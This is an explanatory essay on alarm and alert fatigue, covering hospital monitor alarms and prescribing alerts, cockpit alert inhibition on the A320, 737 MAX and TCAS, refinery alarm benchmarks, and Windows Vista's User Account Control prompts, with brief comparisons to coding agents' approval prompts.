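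## What have hospitals learned about alarm fatigue?

The losses in Herley's calculations were mostly hours and small sums of money. In a hospital, a patient can die if staff ignore an alarm, which gives them good reason to pay attention. Even so, nurses often take several minutes to answer an alarm, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see while prescribing drugs. Several research teams have checked which of these alarms and warnings deserved a response, something browser makers could not do for certificate warnings.

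### How a bedside monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor takes readings from sensors on the patient, such as electrodes that pick up the heart's electrical signals. It raises a parameter alarm when a reading stays outside its set limits for a few seconds, an arrhythmia alarm when the software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, and a technical alarm when the equipment has a problem, such as a loose electrode. The most urgent alarms beep until someone silences them, while the least urgent appear only as text on the screen.

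Some alarms are false. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can disturb the signal enough to make it look like a dangerous heart rhythm. Other alarms are true but need no action, for example because the patient's heart raced but recovered within seconds. Hospital researchers call an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. Better sensors and software can prevent false alarms, but preventing true alarms that need no action requires different alarm limits or a delay before the alarm sounds.

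Staff also set off alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a one-week count of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Of these, 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and only 5% led to a change in treatment.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers all 2,558,760 alarms recorded from 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed.

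Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 of the arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, because the heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings and the monitor kept missing beats. Without this patient, at least about 80% of the alarms would still have been false, so the problem was not limited to one unusual case.

Many of the true alarms needed no action either. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that starts in the lower chambers, and guidelines recommend treating it in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for this rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and all 12 were life-threatening.

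Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but nobody raised the alarm limit from 130. The monitor repeatedly reported the fast heart rate and a persistent irregular rhythm, and alarms averaged 211 an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that monitors should detect such patterns and propose a new limit to the nurse. A coding agent that asks for approval before every test run has a similar fault, though if the tests can change, standing permission to run them is riskier than a new heart-rate limit.

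### The deaths behind the safety rules

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued the alert *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* in April 2013. The alert counts 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

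A man died in 2010 after entering intensive care with a head injury. His rising heart rate and falling oxygen level both set off alarms, but staff didn't respond until about an hour later, when a more urgent alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

The alert calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. The factors it counts are alarms inappropriately turned off (36 incidents), absent or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that were not audible everywhere (25) and improper settings (21). Inattention cannot explain every incident, because in some of them no alarm sounded. Fatigue may still explain why staff turned some of the alarms off, much as a developer tired of approval prompts may disable them. Hospitals reported most incidents voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns against using the numbers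 to estimate how common such incidents are.

A national safety goal followed in 2014. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, it required hospitals to make their alarm systems safer. The current version, in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It requires hospitals to identify their most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether each signal is needed. Hospitals must also decide who may change an alarm's limits or turn it off.

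### Do nurses slow down after many alarms?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1.0% on a general ward. The researchers measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours. Their statistical model gave these response times:

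| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

In the unadjusted ward data, the median response took 8.3 minutes after 80 or more nonactionable alarms, slightly less than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30. Nurses seem to have answered many alarms about as quickly as usual and left others for much longer.

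Either habituation or learned distrust could explain the delays. The text messages on nurses' phones showed only the room number and the word "monitor", so a patient's earlier alarms were one of the few clues to whether the next one mattered. The study was also too small to adjust for how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were.

The same team then ran a larger study, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that this time the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other circumstances did:

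| Circumstance | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse had only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two |
| Nurse had under a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more |
| Patient had needed help after an earlier alarm | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if not |
| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

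Most of these differences look sensible. A parent at the bedside can call for help, and a patient who has already needed treatment is more likely to need it again. Bonafide and colleagues think nurses use such clues to judge intuitively whether an alarm is life-threatening. The difference in experience is harder to interpret. Years of alarms may have worn down the longer-serving nurses, but these nurses may also be better at telling which alarms can wait. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) emphasises the first explanation. Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, which suggests tiredness.

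According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, where the team worked, nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital takes this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms were important. That is encouraging, but there were only 50 such alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may have helped. An alarm counted if a nurse arrived and intervened, so a quick response could itself make an alarm actionable. (Alarms that nobody saw counted too if the reviewers thought they had deserved a response.)

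### What video can show

Video shows whether a patient was in trouble when an alarm sounded and whether a nurse was already at the bedside, which a monitor's log does not record. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the larger study's use of five to seven camera views per recording, including one of the central monitoring station. After training, two reviewers agreed 99.7% of the time on whether an alarm was actionable. Three members of the team spent about 3,370 hours on 551 hours of footage.

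Even so, video cannot show why a nurse took ten minutes to respond. The nurse may have missed the alarm, disbelieved it, or been busy with another patient. Nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 in the 2015 study said the cameras made them respond faster. To find out whether excess alarms slow responses, a hospital would have to reduce them for some randomly chosen patients or units and compare response times.

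### Alerts about prescriptions

When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert that the drug interacts with another one or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. These alerts are the closest clinical match to an agent's approval prompts, because they interrupt someone who wants to get on with a task. But they appear only for orders the software has flagged, and the doctor chose the drug and usually knows what it does.

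Clinicians override most of these alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early research in *Overriding of drug safety alerts*, and later papers cite the review as finding that override rates ranged from 49% to 96%. The rates have stayed high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

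*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue. If overload causes it, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work or must sort through more uninformative alerts. If desensitisation causes it, they should accept a new alert often at first and less often as months pass. The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

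Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given reminder, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. The number of patients or visits a clinician had did not predict overriding.

After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time. Many of these repeats probably gave them no new information, so the figure is weak evidence of inattention. It is still a strong argument against repeating an alert after a clinician has overridden it.

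Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitisation, but their test was weak. It covered only six new reminders, and the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, as Vance and colleagues' experiments suggest, these clinicians may have been used to the new reminders before they first saw them. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of an alert that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

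Timing may also matter. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment. One explained that they open a chart with a specific goal, so updating the patient's resuscitation status is not a priority then.

### When overriding is the right choice

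Doctors often have information that the software lacks, such as that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in many of which experts checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The experts judged 63% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range for drug interaction overrides was 0% to 95%, which is so wide that the studies must have differed in their alerts, their standards or both.

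Two of these studies had similar override rates but very different results:

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, outpatients | 81% | 94% | 5% |
| Dose too high for patient's kidneys | 78% | 29% | 55% |

The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. The doctors who overrode slightly more alerts made far fewer inappropriate overrides, by the experts' standards.

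Different experts judged the two sets of overrides, but the share judged appropriate also varied by type of alert within a single hospital. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Poly and colleagues report that experts judged 98% of the duplicate-drug overrides appropriate, compared with 62% of the interaction overrides.

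An appropriate override doesn't prove that the doctor read the alert. As with approval rates for agents, how people handled the few important cases matters most. Missing those cases can do harm. All five studies that examined adverse drug effects linked inappropriate overrides to more of these effects.

### Have fewer alarms helped patients?

The simplest remedy is to silence alarms that need no action. Drew and colleagues' hospital did this for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a heart rhythm that needs no treatment according to guidelines, and expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Whalen and colleagues, who changed alarm settings at Boston Medical Center, instead gave this rhythm the most urgent alarm so that nurses would look at each one as it occurred. Drew and colleagues object that this interrupts staff for something they should not treat.

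A short delay before an alarm sounds can remove many more alarms. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of old recordings in which waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 would have cut alarms by 70%. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay also postpones the alarms that matter. For ventricular tachycardia, Drew and colleagues considered 30 seconds too long, because every episode that lasted that long in their study was a cardiac arrest. Waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms for that rhythm and kept the alarms for all 12 of those emergencies.

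Changes like these can affect what staff do, though often only modestly. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on handling them and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and then dealing with its cause or telling a doctor. Even with the manual, nurses silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half of alarms.

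The recent review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes three ways to reduce alert fatigue: ranking alerts by severity, asking doctors to justify overriding the serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular doctor is likely to dismiss. All three have proved feasible at single sites. The third could be dangerous if the system learns from careless overrides, and an AI agent's standing permissions carry a similar risk when they come from careless approvals. New monitors can also add to staff workload. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices and found mostly negative effects, such as extra work and interruptions, in 30 and positive effects in 14.

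These results concern noise, workload and staff behaviour, and it is much harder to tell whether patients fared better. Alarm fatigue probably causes only a small share of hospital deaths, so even a successful remedy would barely change the total. In Drew and colleagues' units, 7.6% of patients died in hospital. If fewer alarms prevented a tenth of those deaths, which is optimistic, a trial would need about 18,000 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 461 patients a month, the five units would need more than six years to treat enough patients for both groups. How quickly nurses answer actionable alarms is easier to measure, and would at least show whether reducing alarms had made nurses more responsive.

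## How do cockpits and control rooms decide which alerts to hold back?

Hospitals usually start reducing alarms after staff have put up with too many for years. Aircraft manufacturers have to decide which alerts pilots will see, and when to withhold them, before an airliner enters service. Withholding an alert is called inhibition, and manufacturers must satisfy a regulator that it will not make the aircraft less safe. Refineries and power stations adopted similar methods later, after operators had faced hundreds of alarms in a few minutes.

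### Three levels of urgency

The US rule on cockpit alerts dates from 1977 and prescribed separate coloured lights. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, left it unchanged for more than 30 years, then rewrote it for aircraft that also alert pilots with text, sound and vibration. The new version took effect in January 2011. It appears in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) and defines three levels:

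| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. An advisory needs only a line of text in a place the pilots regularly check. The most urgent warnings, such as the one for flying towards the ground, have their own voice message or tone, so pilots don't lose time finding out what is wrong.

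An unofficial fourth level is no alert at all. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide to meeting the rule, advises manufacturers not to create alerts for conditions the crew doesn't need to know about. For example, pilots may not need to know that one of several identical sensors has failed if the others can do its job.

Two other parts of the rule guard against habituation. Manufacturers must limit their use of red, amber and yellow on anything other than alerts. Pilots must also be able to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system, but the control must not be so easy to reach that they could operate it by "habitual reflexive action". The cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off for as long as it is silenced. A coding tool that put an "always allow" button right beside "allow", and then never reminded the user of the choice, would fail both requirements for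 silencing alerts.

### How an airliner withholds an alert during take-off

The FAA gives three reasons for inhibiting an alert: it could cause harm by distracting the crew, the crew doesn't need the information, or a single higher-level alert can replace several alerts with the same cause. Distraction can be harmful during the take-off run, for example, when pilots may have only a second or two to decide whether a problem is serious enough to stop for. Beyond a speed called V1, they can no longer count on stopping before the end of the runway. Braking hard just below V1 is risky too, so an alert about a minor fault could do more harm than the fault.

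On the Airbus A320, a computer divides each flight into numbered phases according to engine power, speed and height. Phase 3 begins when the first engine reaches take-off power, phase 4 begins at 80 knots, and phase 5 lasts from lift-off to 1,500 feet. Every alert has a list of phases in which the computer withholds it. *21 AIR CONDITIONING*, on the training website AviationHunt, gives the list for a faulty cabin pressure controller as 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which covers take-off and landing. If the controller fails during one of these phases, the computer holds the message until the aircraft enters a phase that isn't on the list, then shows it if the fault is still there.

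An A320 pilot gave an example of a held-back alert in *company policy during take off*, a thread on a pilots' forum. As the crew set take-off power, they heard the electric lock on the cockpit door clack. A generator had failed, but the display didn't report it until they passed 1,500 feet, and they then dealt with it quickly. The failure happened at about 5 knots, when they could easily have stopped. But the aircraft starts holding back alerts when the engines reach take-off power, so the crew took off without knowing about the fault. This did no harm, though some crews might have preferred to know.

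The computer still shows some alerts during take-off. According to the same pilot, low oil pressure in an engine sets off a red warning and a repeating chime throughout the take-off run, and the crew stops if the aircraft has not reached V1. A forum post by aristoclis (2009) compares two alerts about the thrust reversers, which redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The computer withholds the message that a reverser has stopped working, because the crew won't need it until they land. But it shows the alert that a reverser has unlocked and the engine has dropped to idle, even at high speed on the runway, because the aircraft has then lost much of its thrust.

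Manufacturers can also withhold part of an alert. On the Boeing 757, an engine fire normally sets off a bell and a red light. From the moment the pilot raises the nose until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds pass, whichever comes first, a fire produces only a text message. If the fire is still burning when this period ends, the bell and the light come on.

Time limits reduce the chance that a faulty height reading will keep an alert hidden. According to AviationHunt, the A320's phase 5 lasts at most two minutes and phase 7, the final descent, at most three. When either limit runs out, the computer switches to the cruise phase, when it withholds far fewer messages.

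Pilots can inhibit some alerts themselves. For example, if they plan to land with an unusual flap setting, they can prevent the alert for incorrect flaps, and the FAA's guide calls for a clear indication while the alert is off. Inhibiting an alert can be dangerous when the alert is a nuisance on most flights. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that pilots who fly low sometimes switch off the spoken terrain alerts. The FAA warned that if the weather then gets worse and they lose track of where they are, they may fly into the ground.

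### One fault, many alerts

A single fault can disable several systems. If an Airbus loses hydraulic pressure, for example, some of the flight controls may stop working. The display puts the hydraulic failure first, with the steps for handling it, and lists the affected systems separately as secondary failures. Without this grouping, the pilots would have to work out that the failures had a single cause.

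Grouping works only if the designers have worked out beforehand which alerts a fault will set off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found a serious gap in this analysis for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and one faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

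The NTSB's 2019 *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how Boeing had tested the danger in a simulator by moving the horizontal tail as MCAS would and watching how pilots reacted. The pilots saw a control wheel turning and the nose dropping, and felt the control column get heavier. Boeing concluded that crews would quickly recognise the problem and follow a known procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves the tail.

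But Boeing had not simulated the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the bad reading that activated MCAS also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off messages that the captain's and first officer's instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The crews had to find the right procedure among several that seemed to apply. A different crew had flown the Indonesian aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They did switch off the motor, but only after several nose-down movements, and went through three checklists before landing safely. None of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed.

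The NTSB established that Boeing had tested pilots' response to a danger without the alerts that would accompany it. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described this as a gap between the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification and what the crews experienced. The NTSB didn't measure how much the extra alerts slowed the crews, and the alerts were not the only problem. In the Indonesian accident, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and a crew with no other alerts might still have lost control.

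The NTSB also compared the crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped that crew realize that the speed probes were blocked. Among its seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to require displays that show pilots clearly what to do first.

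### When the missing alert mattered

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on a display. A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. Pilots learn to obey a resolution advisory promptly, even if it contradicts air traffic control, but not to change course because of a traffic advisory alone.

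TCAS withholds some of these alerts near the ground. In a descending aircraft, it stops giving resolution advisories below 900 feet. Below 400 feet, it also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud, but still shows the word "TRAFFIC" on the screen.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, at about 278 feet. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's crew got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They were busy with a difficult turn towards the runway at night, and the spoken alert didn't include the other aircraft's position. No resolution advisory followed because the jet was too low. The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have obeyed one, which might have prevented the collision.

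The limit made sense in the early days of TCAS, when aircraft waiting to take off set off resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders, the devices that answer TCAS's radio signals, can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can now avoid many of these nuisance alerts. But nobody lowered the limit. The safety case for inhibiting an alert can therefore go out of date even if the software works as designed.

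The NTSB also simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the planned successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa has the same height limits, so it gave no resolution advisory either, though its traffic advisory came about 8 seconds earlier. When the investigators changed it to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near miss or collision fell by more than 90%.

That is strong evidence about this accident, but it doesn't settle where the limit should be. The investigators studied this case because two aircraft had collided, while a lower limit would also affect thousands of landings in which nothing is wrong, and a needless instruction to climb is most disruptive just before touchdown. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether a lower limit is feasible, and to require it on existing aircraft only if it is. It listed the limitations of the alerting systems as a contributing factor, not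 the probable cause. It put more weight on the helicopter route, which ran too close to the runway approach, and on the reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

Silence is less reassuring when the system may be withholding an alert, so crews need to know when an alert is unavailable. TCAS shows "TA ONLY" on the traffic display when it is holding back resolution advisories, but a crew in the middle of a night landing may not have time to read this and think about what it implies.

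The helicopter crew had the opposite problem, an alert that nobody was likely to notice. Their tablets ran an app that could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots rarely looked at their tablets when flying low, and their helmets could not receive the app's audio.

A better detector can sometimes give fewer alerts without missing more dangers. The NTSB mentions FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% while giving 65% fewer alerts than the older system. ACAS Xa has more precise data on where other aircraft are heading, so it can ignore more of those that will pass at a safe distance.

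### Control rooms that showed everything

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor partly melted down. The President's Commission that investigated found that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant alarms. The firm that designed the plant had recognised during the design stage that there might be too many, but never solved the problem.

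A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on an ordinary day. To notice a new one, an operator had to remember which were already on. The Commission still thought the room might be adequate for normal operation, but judged it seriously deficient in an accident. Operators of other alarm systems may also be able to cope with a poor design when little is going wrong, so the design may not be properly tested until an emergency.

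The flood of alarms lasted longer at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. On 24 July 1994, several hours after a thunderstorm disrupted the plant, an explosion and fires damaged it. The official investigation found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, they had enough time to press the button that acknowledges an alarm but hardly enough to read it.

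Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, concluded in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. The control system also showed a closed valve as open, and the screens gave no overview of the plant. Staff had modified equipment without assessing the consequences, and tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the screens might still have misled them.

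Good alarm management includes adding needed alarms as well as removing others. The lessons in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* include limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. The vessel that collects liquid before gas reaches the refinery's flare had overfilled, and the summary also recommends a critical high-level alarm for such vessels.

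### Alarm limits for process plants

Two documents now guide most of this work. EEMUA 191 is a guide that an association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2 is a standard that the International Society of Automation issued ten years later. Both give benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle:

| Situation | Benchmark for one operator |
|---|---|
| Steady operation (EEMUA 191) | Under 1 in 10 minutes is very likely to be acceptable; over 1 a minute is very likely to be unacceptable |
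| First 10 minutes after a major upset (EEMUA 191) | Under 10 should be manageable; over 100 is definitely excessive |
| Whole day (ISA-18.2) | About 150 is very likely to be acceptable; about 300 is the most that is manageable |

The Milford Haven operators received alarms at 25 times the rate that EEMUA 191 describes as manageable after an upset, though two people shared them. The intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied averaged 187 audible alarms per bed per day, so a nursing post with two patients would exceed the daily maximum for a refinery operator. Forty approval prompts in an hour would be almost seven times the acceptable alarm rate for steady operation. The last comparison is rough because an operator may need several minutes to diagnose an alarm, while many prompts take a few seconds to judge.

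Every alarm must call for a response, and this rule matters more than the benchmarks based on it. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires the operator to act in time. An event that requires no action belongs in a log or on a status screen.

To apply this rule, a team of engineers and operators reviews each proposed alarm before installing it, a process called rationalisation. They write down what could cause the alarm, what the operator should do, how long the operator has, and what happens if nobody acts. They use the last two answers to set the alarm's priority. Suppose a cooling pump has a spare that starts automatically. An alarm for the first pump stopping would fail the review because the operator has nothing to do, but an alarm for the spare failing to start would pass. Anyone who later wants to add an alarm or change its limit must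 go through a similar review, which prevents the number of alarms from gradually rising again.

Plants also withhold alarms temporarily. Engineers can program the system to suppress a low-flow alarm while the equipment is deliberately shut down, much as an airliner suppresses some messages during certain phases of flight. Operators can "shelve" an alarm, for example when a broken sensor keeps setting it off. The system lists the shelved alarms, records each shelving, and restores each alarm after a set time so that no one forgets it is off.

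Some plants meet the benchmarks, at least during steady operation. In a 2005 study for an industry consortium, Reising and Montgomery compared operators' consoles with EEMUA 191. They concluded that the alarm rate for steady operation was achievable, but the rate after a major upset would be hard to reach with the methods then in use. That is a significant weakness, because the trouble at both Three Mile Island and Milford Haven came during upsets.

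It is harder to show that meeting the benchmarks prevents accidents. Refinery explosions are so rare that a single site can learn almost nothing by comparing the years before and after it reduced its alarms, and hospitals have a similar problem studying deaths. A plant could also meet the target by deleting alarms it needs. The accidents are good evidence that operators can't cope with 25 alarms a minute, but little evidence that the limit should be ten in ten minutes rather than five or twenty. The benchmarks rest largely on engineers' experience.

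### What makes it safe to hold an alert back

Airliners and process plants have a fairly stable set of parts, and engineers can list most of the ways each part might fail. This lets Airbus specify, for every alert, the flight phases in which to hold it back. Engineers can still overlook a combination of familiar alerts, as they did on the 737 MAX. Such rules are much harder to write for a coding agent, which may write a command that nobody has seen before.

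The people who receive the alerts are trained, too. The FAA's guide assumes that the right response to an alert comes from a checklist, the pilots' training or basic flying skill. Training also helps when alerts are withheld, since pilots who know that the aircraft holds back alerts about minor faults during take-off will not take silence as proof that everything works.

Manufacturers have to justify withheld alerts to a certifying authority. The FAA expects them to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not reduce safety. It also wants pilots with a range of backgrounds to evaluate the alerts, individually and in combination, in realistic conditions. This review can fail, as it did when the FAA accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

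When these checks fail, independent investigators can find out why and publish the results. They have flight recorders, radar data and the power to question the people involved, so they can establish which alerts a crew received and which the system held back. But they usually arrive after people have died, and the NTSB can only recommend changes. The original reason for the TCAS limit no longer applied, but no one acted on that until after a collision. A scheduled review of every inhibition, like the review process plants do before they change an alarm, might have caught the problem earlier.

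## What happened when operating systems began asking permission?

When Microsoft released Windows Vista to the public in January 2007, it included User Account Control (UAC), which asked the user's permission whenever a program needed administrator rights. These prompts resemble an AI agent's approval prompts more closely than cockpit alerts do, because they covered a whole class of actions, harmless or not, and often concerned something the user had just asked for. They seem to have changed software more than they improved users' decisions.

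### Why Vista asked

An administrator account can change almost anything on a Windows computer, including its security settings and other people's files. A standard account can change little beyond its own user's files and settings. Windows NT offered such accounts from its first version, but Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes working in one before Vista as ranging from painful to useless. On Windows XP, for example, people needed administrator rights even to look at the time zone settings, according to Russinovich's *User Account Control*, a 2009 article in Microsoft's technical magazine.

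Software makers contributed to the problem. Because most of their customers were administrators, many programs saved personal data in folders meant for the whole system, and nobody noticed until someone tried to run them from a standard account. People then had to be administrators to use the programs, so the developers had no reason to change them. In 2008, 75% of Windows machines, excluding servers, had only one account, with full administrator rights.

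Vista gave administrators two sets of rights when they logged in and ran their programs with the limited set. If a program needed the full set, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows dimmed the screen and asked the user to allow or cancel. The dimmed screen was a separate "secure desktop" that other programs could not draw on or click in, so a virus could not approve its own request. Someone with a standard account saw a similar prompt but had to enter an administrator's password, so parents could decide what their children installed.

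In October 2008, Ben Fathi, who was in charge of developing the core of Windows, explained the aims of User Account Control (UAC) on Microsoft's *Engineering Windows 7* blog. His post, *User Account Control*, said Microsoft wanted people to know about changes to their system before they happened, and wanted software to work without administrator rights. Russinovich put the second aim first and called the prompts a convenience, not primarily a security measure. If people had needed to switch accounts for every administrative task, most would have switched to the administrator account once and stayed there, and developers would have kept writing software that needed administrator rights. OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control* more bluntly called UAC a "pressure tool" for making programmers, including Microsoft's own, write software that worked in limited accounts.

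### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft collected data from customers who had agreed to share it. Fathi published these figures, in which a session runs from login to logout, or for 24 hours:

| | Early Vista | After Service Pack 1, or in August 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Different programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
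| Prompts approved by home users with administrator accounts | 89% | 91% |

Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, as it is with AI agents, and Microsoft didn't report how many of the requests were malicious. But the rate rose slightly as prompts became less common, which doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts alone would make people more selective.

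A laboratory study at Microsoft gives better evidence that people weren't taking the prompts in. Only 13% of participants could say specifically why they had seen one, and some did not remember seeing a prompt at all. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, which showed where a file had come from and highlighted verified publishers, 83% could explain the prompt. Fathi does not say how many people took part in either test, and people may give a design extra attention just because it is new. Explaining a prompt is also easier than recognising a malicious program.

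Independent researchers found that many people lacked the knowledge they needed to answer the prompts well. Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov studied 45 Windows users in *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010). All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a limited account or the risks of a powerful one. The researchers concluded that 69% did not apply UAC correctly. People who don't know what administrator rights are can hardly judge whether a program should have them, even if they see few prompts.

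Some of the prompts were redundant. A person who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer might confirm a security message from the browser and then immediately have to confirm another from UAC. One customer complained to Microsoft about being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do".

### Did the prompts change software?

The number of programs causing prompts fell by 78%, and Fathi credited software makers with updating their products. That may overstate their contribution. The early count covers Vista's "first several months" and the later one comes from August 2008. If Microsoft counted over a longer period the first time, it would have picked up more of the rarely used programs. People also install less software and change fewer settings once they have had a computer for a while, as Fathi acknowledged. The improvement for users was also much smaller than 78%, since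 the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third.

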